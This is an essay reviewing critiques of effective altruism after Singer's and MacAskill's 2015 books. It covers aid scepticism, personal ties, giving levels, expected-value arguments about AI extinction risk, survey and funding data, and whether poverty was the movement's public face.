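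Acemoglu's objection applies to small, successful charities as well. He argued that when outsiders take over services people expect from the state, it becomes harder to build trust in the state and to persuade citizens to oversee it. He compared such charities to vigilantes, who may be welcome at first but leave people wondering why they should pay for police. A trial that counts deaths in villages with and without bednets would not detect this kind of harm. MacAskill addressed related worries in *Aid Scepticism and Effective Altruism*, a later reply to the philosopher Larry Temkin, and argued that Temkin had too little evidence for his conclusions.

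Singer told the forum that effective altruists would work for political reform whenever its expected value was higher than that of more limited programmes. He added that nobody can refute effective altruism by showing that another strategy works better, because effective altruists would then adopt it. Ben Kuhn, in *The Slippery Utilitarian*, rightly objected that this defends only the principle. Effective altruism is also a group of people who have reached conclusions about what to do, and Singer's critics were saying that those conclusions were wrong. In a comment on Kuhn's post, Luke Muehlhauser answered the critics more concretely than Singer had, pointing out that the Open Philanthropy Project, a collaboration between GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, already had programmes on criminal justice reform, immigration and macroeconomic policy, though they were just getting started.

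Later in the same reply, Singer made a better argument, that donors often don't know the root causes of poverty and may be unable to change the ones they do know. Treating the symptoms still saves lives and preserves sight, which he called "Not bad for Band-Aids". After Deaton and fourteen other economists criticised what they called the "aid effectiveness" craze, Singer argued in The Japan Times (2018) that donors are likely to do more good by helping individuals than by trying to remove root causes.

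Deaton proposed instead to send idealistic students to Washington or London to oppose the arms trade, protectionist tariffs and trade deals that benefit only drug companies. He later recalled that when he asked Singer why he never spoke about the arms trade, Singer said it was too hard. The two men seem to disagree mostly about the odds of success, and neither estimated them. Rubenstein gives a reason for caution in section 1502 of the American Dodd-Frank Act, which requires companies to show that minerals they import from conflict-prone parts of Congo are not "conflict minerals". American and Congolese activists have argued that the law did little to stop the fighting and made miners' lives much worse.

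In the forum, Gabriel argued that effective altruists care about the greatest total gain in wellbeing, so they overlook people who are hard to reach or whose disabilities limit how much they can gain. Singer replied that effective altruists have no shared position on whether justice matters for its own sake. This doesn't answer the objection. On MacAskill's figures, for example, an extra year of life counts as 1 QALY for a healthy person and 0.4 for a blind one, so a donor who maximised QALYs would save the healthy person first.

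*Must do better*, a review of both books in *Radical Philosophy*, argues that effective altruists' insistence on evidence keeps them from taking precautions against long-term threats such as climate change. This criticism is unfair to MacAskill, whose argument about extreme warming gives weight to outcomes that no trial can test.

### Personal ties and the Fistula Foundation

Srinivasan also objected to how MacAskill treats personal attachments. MacAskill had visited the Hamlin Fistula Hospital in Addis Ababa, which treats women left incontinent by a childbirth injury, and had hugged some of the patients. He decided not to give to the Fistula Foundation, an American charity that he says mainly funds this hospital, because he thought he could help people more by giving elsewhere. He considered it "arbitrary" that he had seen this problem up close and not some other.

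Srinivasan agreed that MacAskill's connection to the women was arbitrary, but argued that our ties to friends and relatives are arbitrary too, and they still shape what we ought to do. She suggested that even a brief hug might change what he owed the women. To MacAskill's appeal to fairness towards people he never met, whom the same money could help more, she answered that it is just as unfair for the Ethiopian women to have a condition that costs too much to be "worth" treating. That may be so, but a donor with a fixed sum has to leave someone out. The unfairness is a reason to find more money for fistula, but it doesn't show that the money available should go to the patients MacAskill happened to meet.

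Srinivasan is more persuasive about friends. If a friend has just been bereaved, you should stay and console her because she is your friend, not because you have already done enough good elsewhere. Effective altruists can approve of staying, since they don't think every hour must go to charity. Rubenstein makes a similar point about gifts between people who are close, such as sponsoring a niece's dance-a-thon. An effective altruist can count these as personal spending, so long as they don't replace donations that do the most good. Singer suggested that a parent whose child had died of leukaemia might give a little to leukaemia research and more to a charity that helps children in developing countries. Effective altruists can therefore make room for personal ties, but Srinivasan's point was about the reason for honouring them.

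The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, noticed that several critics rely on this first-personal view of morality. John Gray, reviewing Singer's book for the *New York Review of Books*, borrowed the philosopher Bernard Williams's argument that utilitarianism threatens people's integrity by making them responsible for every evil they could have prevented. McMahan replied that Singer's arguments for helping do not depend on utilitarianism or any other theory, so critics have to find a mistake in the arguments themselves. This reply defends Singer well, because the drowning child example persuades many people who are not utilitarians. MacAskill's choice between charities also depends on the claim that donors should ignore personal connections when deciding whom to help.

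The foundation's chief executive, Kate Grant, made a different complaint in *“Doing Good” Needed to Be Done a Bit Better*, published on 30 July 2015. She wrote that MacAskill had described the foundation's work from information more than six years old. The foundation had begun funding treatment worldwide in February 2009. Since then it had raised more than $27 million and given 15 per cent of that to the Hamlin hospital, which received nothing in 2014. Nearly 95 per cent of the operations the foundation paid for took place elsewhere. Singer's organisation, The Life You Can Save, was recommending the foundation at the time.

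MacAskill could have learned this from GiveWell, a source he trusted. GiveWell had recorded that the foundation divided its 2009 grants among five recipients and in 2010 added hospitals in places including Bangladesh, Cameroon, Niger, Nigeria and Senegal. Srinivasan's review, published eight weeks after Grant's article, still describes the foundation as the hospital's main benefactor.

The mistake weakens the example but doesn't refute his argument for impartiality. By 2014, a gift to the foundation would not have reached the hospital he had visited, so his personal connection gave him little reason to donate there. The mistake also leaves open whether other charities did more good, since a fair comparison would have to use the foundation's current work. GiveWell's *A conversation with Kate Grant and Lindsey Pollaczek* (2018) records a later interview, part of an investigation into whether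 donors could pay for additional fistula operations.

### How much to give

Srinivasan turned Kristof's question about where to stop into a dilemma in her review. MacAskill wants people to do the most good they can, but he also says that a "cushy lifestyle" is fine for someone who gives a lot. Srinivasan argued that if he means people should do the most good they can, his readers have to change their lives almost beyond recognition. If he means only that they should make things better, he has no new moral insight to offer, because every decent person already agrees.

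Effective altruists replied that there is a third position, which is to set aside a substantial share of one's resources, usually at least a tenth, and do the most good possible with it. This is coherent, but many decent people would disagree with it. For example, someone who gives a tenth of her income to train guide dogs is trying to make things better, but MacAskill would tell her to pay for trachoma surgery instead.

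Stopping at a tenth of one's income is harder to justify. In *Moral Renegades*, a July 2016 review of *Doing Good Better*, Simpson observed that the reasoning for giving something soon leads towards giving up nearly everything. By MacAskill's figures, a dollar is worth about 127 times as much to a poor Indian farmer as to an American earning $28,000. After the American gives away a tenth of her income, she has $25,200 left and the ratio is still about 115, so if the first ratio is a strong reason to give, the second is too.

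MacAskill and Ord hold themselves to a higher standard than they ask of others. Srinivasan reports that MacAskill had committed to giving away everything he earned above £20,000, and Ord everything above £18,000. MacAskill told Thompson that you should spend a good amount of your money on improving the world, but "shouldn't beat yourself up" over keeping the rest. Asking less of others makes sense as a way to recruit people, since more of them will agree to give a tenth than to give nearly everything. Singer's book describes a couple who give away half their income. One of them, Julia Wise, told him that they don't feel deprived, because the other half is "a princely sum by world standards".

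### Rubenstein's "hidden curriculum"

Rubenstein reviewed both books for *Ethics & International Affairs* in late 2016. She thought they had shown that people should compare what their donations achieve, and that the movement could answer some of the usual objections. It could allow for gifts between friends. It could also answer the charge that political advocacy does more good than aid because it addresses root causes. Effective altruists already value both doing the most good and being certain of doing some good, so they could give more weight to the first and support promising efforts that are unlikely to succeed.

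She was more troubled by what the movement teaches without meaning to, which she called its hidden curriculum. She identified four lessons:

1. Effective altruists are heroic rescuers.
2. Doing good is largely an individual project.
3. Doing the most good does not require listening to the people affected.
4. Anger is not an appropriate response to severe poverty.

The first two are easy to find in the books. Wage imagines himself kicking open the door of a burning building, and MacAskill uses the same scene. Rubenstein thinks this scene encourages donors to see the poor as helpless and to overlook their own part in causing or profiting from poverty. MacAskill also presents giving as an amazing deal, and Singer describes effective altruists as people who like to do a little better each year. Both descriptions keep donors' attention on themselves. Rubenstein fears that donors will find it harder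 to imagine joint action, such as the struggle for civil rights.

The third lesson repeats a criticism that Rubenstein had made in the *Boston Review*, where she cited the slogan "Nothing About Us Without Us". Poor people seldom have the time or money to join the movement, and she found no sign that its members were consulting activists in poor countries. Deaton had also asked why the poor were never invited to take part. Singer answered that GiveDirectly, which gives cash to extremely poor families, neither forces them to accept the money nor tells them how to spend it. This lets families control their own budgets, but they still have no say in which programmes donors fund.

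Rubenstein contrasts the books' cheerfulness with anger at injustice. Singer's preface plays down guilt, and Giving What We Can told contributors to its blog that it used photographs of "smiley, happy people". She argues that someone who considers only a child's welfare may see the child's malaria as bad luck. If a corrupt elite has drained the public health budget, the malaria is also an injustice, and she thinks anger is part of recognising that. She admits that the alternatives have drawbacks. Charities that avoid heroic stories often use pictures of pitiful victims instead, which she thinks is at least as bad. Solidarity with a particular group is also difficult for donors who will leave as soon as a better option appears.

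She says she has no evidence of how far members have absorbed these lessons. Her examples show what the books encourage, but the burning building example might persuade a reader to give to GiveDirectly without making her think of herself as a hero. Finding out would require asking members how they see themselves and the people they help.

### Readers and pledges

MacAskill's book got a lot of attention. His list of coverage has more than fifty entries from April 2015 to September 2016, including a review by the philosopher Thomas Nagel in the *Times Literary Supplement* and appearances on the podcasts of Tim Ferriss and Sam Harris. The book also persuaded one of its critics, Srinivasan, to set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly when she was halfway through reading it.

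Giving What We Can had 2,014 members when Rubenstein wrote in 2016 and 11,539 in 2026, which is growth of about 19 per cent a year. Both counts date from after the books came out, so they can't show whether the books made membership grow faster. People could also discover the movement through its blogs, local groups, conferences and TED talks, or through MacAskill's later writing.

The value of the pledges rose quickly at first. Srinivasan put it at more than $400 million in September 2015, and Rubenstein at more than $780 million about a year later. The timing is consistent with the books having helped, but the organisation was also recruiting in other ways during the same year. Most of the money was promised over the rest of members' careers. By 2016 they had donated a little over $16 million, about 2 per cent of what they had pledged.

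## Did the poverty-focused image match the movement's own concerns?

The American edition of *Doing Good Better* came out in the last week of July 2015. That Friday, effective altruists gathered at Google's offices in Mountain View, California, for a three-day conference called Effective Altruism Global. Dylan Matthews, a journalist sympathetic to the movement, wrote in the Vox article *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) that effective altruism had begun mostly as a fight against poverty and was "becoming more and more about funding computer science research" to prevent an AI apocalypse. Several people told him that, by comparison, global poverty was a "rounding error".

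Matthews suspected that computer scientists had talked each other into believing that computer science would save the world. Srinivasan took up this suspicion seven weeks later in her review of MacAskill's book. She noted that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn were all major funders of existential risk research, and asked who wouldn't want to believe that their own work had overwhelming humanitarian importance.

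Ryan Carey objected in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (Carey, 2015) that critics would call people worried about AI uninformed if they weren't computer scientists and self-serving if they were. He added that some had changed direction because of the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had originally wanted to build advanced AI but turned to making it safe. An argument can also be right even if the people making it have suspicious motives.

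### The expected value of preventing extinction

The argument that Matthews heard at the conference starts with the number of people who might live in the future. Bostrom estimated that there could be 10⁵² of them, if humanity learns to travel between the stars and to run human minds on computers. Srinivasan allows this estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being right. She then supposes that someone can reduce the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰. The expected number of lives saved is:

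10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰

Srinivasan writes that this is a hundred billion times better than saving a billion people. Her figure works out to 10²⁰ lives, so her multiple is too small by a factor of ten billion. The mistake comes from a sentence by Bostrom that Matthews had quoted. An error of that size would ruin any of MacAskill's calculations about bednets, but it makes no practical difference here, because either number is far larger than the number of lives a poverty charity could save.

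Matthews objected to the argument with a thought experiment, reproduced in *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021). He imagines a wizard who says that humanity will die out unless you give him $10 to cast a spell. You almost certainly don't believe him. But if you think there is even a tiny chance that he's right, then by the same reasoning, you should pay him. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's Mugging.

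Matthews also argued that nobody can estimate such small probabilities. A $1,000 gift to MIRI might cut the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷ and save an enormous number of expected lives, or it might cut the risk by a number with dozens more zeros after the decimal point and save less than a trillionth of a life. He saw no way to tell which was closer to the truth.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in *Stop Adding Zeroes*, on Slate Star Codex, that we can rule out the smaller number, which he counted as 10⁻⁶⁶. He imagined a researcher about to switch on a dangerous AI. A tornado carries him off, a meteorite hits him, and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. A newspaper then reports that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have tied in the presidential election, and that the researcher has won the lottery for the second week running. Alexander put the probability of all this at 10⁻⁶⁵,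 so Matthews's smaller number implied that a donation to MIRI was ten times less likely to work than these events were to happen.

The choice between these numbers matters because they fall on opposite sides of the break-even point. At MacAskill's price of $3,400 per death prevented, $1,000 spent on bednets saves about 0.3 lives. If Bostrom's estimate has a 1 per cent chance of being right, the same donation to MIRI would do as much good if it reduced the risk of extinction by about 3 × 10⁻⁵¹. Alexander is right that it takes extraordinary confidence to put the chance of success below that.

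But a donation could also increase the risk. Matthews worried that more AI research might bring the catastrophe closer, and the calculation has to subtract the chance of doing harm from the chance of helping. If a donor doesn't know which is larger, a bigger future raises both the possible benefit and the possible harm. Carey answered that much of the work consisted of forecasting, persuading researchers and talking to politicians, and that it would be odd if all of it backfired.

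Carey also made a better case that needs neither tiny probabilities nor 10⁵² people. A campaign volunteer has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an American presidential election, and nobody calls volunteering Pascal's Mugging. And even if people in the next dozen generations matter only a tenth as much as we do, together they count for 1.2 times as much as everyone alive now, provided each generation is as large as ours.

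This version is easier to believe, but it needs evidence that the work has a reasonable chance of succeeding. A commenter on Carey's post asked for that evidence. The reply listed some theoretical results, millions of dollars in donations, a popular book by Bostrom and meetings with the British and German governments, but conceded that none of it "yet shows the path to friendly AI". Singer had expressed the same doubt to Matthews that year. The doubt was reasonable in 2015, but it was also a reason to pay a few people to look for an answer.

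Two members of the Centre for Effective Altruism also answered Matthews, saying that people focused on AI were a minority, that effective altruism was a "big tent", and that nobody could defend dismissing the suffering of the poor. They noted that just before the panel Matthews described, the conference had heard from a Google executive who directed $100 million a year towards education, development and renewable energy. Alexander also wanted a broad movement, but he wrote that existential risk "isn't the most useful public face for effective altruism" and that everyone, including Yudkowsky, agreed.

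### What members supported in 2014 and 2015

Surveys from before and after the conference provide a check on the claim that AI was a minority interest. In *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, Hurford, Reese and colleagues analysed answers from 813 self-described effective altruists, who could each choose several causes. Poverty had 579 supporters (71 per cent) and AI risk had 332 (41 per cent). Just over half the sample, 441 people, chose at least one of AI, another existential risk or the far future.

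Their donations followed a similar order. In 2013, 211 of them gave to the Against Malaria Foundation and 77 to MIRI, which was the fourth most popular charity.

These figures come from people the organisers could easily reach, many of them through LessWrong, a forum on rationality where AI risk was a common subject. A commenter on Wildeford's *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* (2015), which announced the results, compared the method to surveying Oxford's Christians by asking priests to spread the word. If the Catholic priest were the keenest, the survey would find that most Christians in Oxford are Catholic. He thought LessWrong readers might be over-represented by a few per cent or by a factor of three.

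Hurford and colleagues broke down the answers by where people had found the survey, which gives some idea of how much this matters:

| Found the survey through | People | Supported poverty | Supported existential risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LessWrong | 288 | 65.6% | 45.5% |
| Effective altruism Facebook group | 165 | 75.8% | 40.0% |
| Personal contact | 121 | 71.1% | 33.9% |

Poverty comes first in all three groups, and at least a third of each group supports work on existential risk. Weighting the groups differently would therefore change the percentages, but poverty would still come first. Reweighting wouldn't correct for people the survey missed, and Giving What We Can did not email the survey to its members. Their pledge was then about poverty, so including more of them would probably have increased poverty's lead.

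*The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists* (Cundy, 2016) used a larger sample of 2,352 members, again recruited by convenience. Poverty was the top priority for 37 per cent. Research into which causes to prioritise came second with 9.4 per cent, so AI risk had no more than that. The organisers launched the survey in November, three months after Matthews's article.

The public image was therefore right about the most popular cause but understated interest in the others. A reader of *Doing Good Better* would be unlikely to guess that about two in five of the effective altruists surveyed a year earlier supported work on AI risk.

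### Where the money went

Poverty was even further ahead in funding. GiveWell tracked $28.2 million in donations to its recommended charities in 2014 and $110.1 million in the year from February 2015. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* estimates that organisations working on AI safety spent $1.75 million in 2014 and $3.3 million in 2015. The poverty charities received about 16 times as much as the AI safety organisations spent in the first year, and about 33 times as much in the second.

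Most of the increase came from one foundation, Good Ventures. It gave about $70 million, including a three-year grant of $25 million to GiveDirectly, according to the post *GiveWell money moved in 2015*. Other donors gave almost $40 million, still twelve times what the AI groups spent.

The comparison is rough, because many of GiveWell's donors had nothing to do with the movement, and a year's spending on AI leaves out grants that organisations had received but not yet used. *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain* (2016) mentions one such grant, of $1.5 million, from the Future of Life Institute to a new research centre that Bostrom was setting up. That was nearly half of what the whole field spent in 2015. But no plausible correction would close a gap of more than $100 million.

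The funding figures also don't show what the movement's leaders hoped to do next. In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project made AI safety a priority.

### Was poverty the movement's public face?

Gleiberman thinks the views of ordinary members don't reliably show what the movement was for. She distinguishes "grassroots" effective altruists, who thought it was about effective giving, from the founders, funders and staff who set its direction. Drawing on 4,836 public documents, she argues that this core group cared about existential risk from the start and emphasized poverty to win the public's trust.

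Much of her evidence is about who knew whom and when. Ord was working with Bostrom by 2004 and had the idea for Giving What We Can in 2007, while he was a researcher at Bostrom's institute. Bostrom helped create the organisation's first logo. Nick Beckstead, who started its first American chapter in 2010, was soon writing a doctorate on the long-term future while talking to the press about poverty. In 2012 MacAskill wrote approvingly that newcomers tended to start with poverty or animal suffering and "often are convinced by the arguments for existential risk mitigation".

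Gleiberman also argues that the movement's vocabulary helped people make this change, because they were already using terms that had a further meaning among committed members. In public, impartiality meant that a child in Africa matters as much as one nearby. Committed members also took it to mean that someone born in a million years matters as much as someone alive today.

This explains well how a movement known publicly for bednets could hold a conference where people talked about AI all weekend. It fits less well with the $110 million, which would be an extraordinary amount to spend if poverty were only an advertisement for another cause. The people who received the bednets also benefited, whatever the leaders thought about AI.

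Neither Singer nor MacAskill kept the other cause, extinction risk, secret. In his last chapter, Singer openly advised leading with poverty, which is very close to the strategy Gleiberman describes. He also told readers "never mind" if discussions about extinction led "in strange directions", and Gleiberman infers that he took his friends' interest in AI for a thought experiment. She says the agenda was "hidden in plain sight", which seems fair, since someone who finished Singer's book would have known about it but someone who only read newspaper articles about bednets probably wouldn't.

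MacAskill describes a slower change of mind. His 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* defends longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. In articles promoting the book, which Gleiberman quotes, he said that he took a long time to accept this view and that the thought of helping unknown future people "initially left me cold". In the book he says he tried to write the case "that would have convinced me a decade ago". He has also recalled attending seminars on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013, before it was published.

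His account explains why *Doing Good Better* includes global catastrophes among the causes worth considering without putting them first. It fits poorly with what he wrote in 2012 but doesn't contradict it. He could have noticed that the argument persuaded his friends, and been glad that they took it seriously, before it persuaded him. The seminars show that he knew the argument well by 2015, but not how much of it he believed.

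Data on other members show that many people did change their minds. *Have EA priorities changed over time* (Hurford and Barnett, 2017) compares the answers of 184 people who took both the 2015 and 2017 surveys. About 36 of them came to see AI as a top or near-top priority and 7 stopped doing so, a net gain of 29. Poverty had a net loss of 8. These results are consistent with slow persuasion, but also with a deliberate effort to recruit people through poverty and then interest them in AI. Hurford and Barnett also warn that the evidence of a move away from poverty is unclear, partly because newcomers gave poverty less priority than longer-standing members did in 2015, but more in 2017.

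By 2022, highly engaged members were more likely than less engaged ones to put longtermist causes first. Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey Cause Prioritization* found that 47 per cent of highly engaged members gave their highest rating only to a longtermist cause, and 13 per cent only to a cause such as global poverty. Among less engaged members, the figures were 26 and 31 per cent. This looks like Gleiberman's division between core and public, but a commenter noted that the survey's measure of engagement depends heavily on working directly for the movement. Someone who gives half her salary to malaria charities may therefore count as less engaged than someone with a job in AI safety.

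The two explanations differ mainly about why MacAskill wrote so little about AI in 2015. He may have found the case unconvincing, or thought that readers would, or both. Gleiberman did no interviews because she expected members to be less candid with her than on their own forums. Public posts show what people said and when, but people write them for an audience, and someone who is undecided can write the same sentence as someone who is being tactful. MacAskill's recollections in 2022 have a similar weakness, since he was promoting a book at the time. Drafts of *Doing Good Better* or letters to his editor would be better evidence.

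The most direct statement of motive that Gleiberman quotes is about another organisation, Raising for Effective Giving. In 2018 Jonas Vollmer said that his group prioritised the long-term future, but that "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities". So at least one group chose its public message because it made fundraising easier. Gleiberman doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith, and says she has no doubt that effective altruists sincerely believe they are doing good.

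### Singer and MacAskill since 2015

Singer has become more worried about the movement's direction. *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* reports his warning that making existential risk the public face of effective altruism would threaten its chances of becoming a broad movement. His objection then, as in his book, was about recruitment.

He went further in "The Hinge of History", an October 2021 essay for Project Syndicate. He argued that if extinction becomes the overriding concern, every present problem shrinks to almost nothing beside it, and people can use the distant future to justify nearly anything. He compared this to the way Soviet leaders had used Marx's vision of a communist future. He still wanted to reduce the risk of extinction, preferably by means that also help people alive now, such as getting them out of poverty and into school. *The Most Good You Can Do* ends with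 much the same advice. In a 2022 paper on AI ethics, he and Yip Fai Tse argued that the field should take account of harm to animals.

MacAskill has moved the other way and now works mostly on AI. In March 2025 he and Fin Moorhouse published "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", which argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Besides a machine takeover, they want people to prepare for new weapons, small groups using AI to seize power, and the question of what humans would owe to digital minds. That August, in the essay series "Better Futures", MacAskill argued that making the future go well if humanity survives may matter even more than ensuring its survival.
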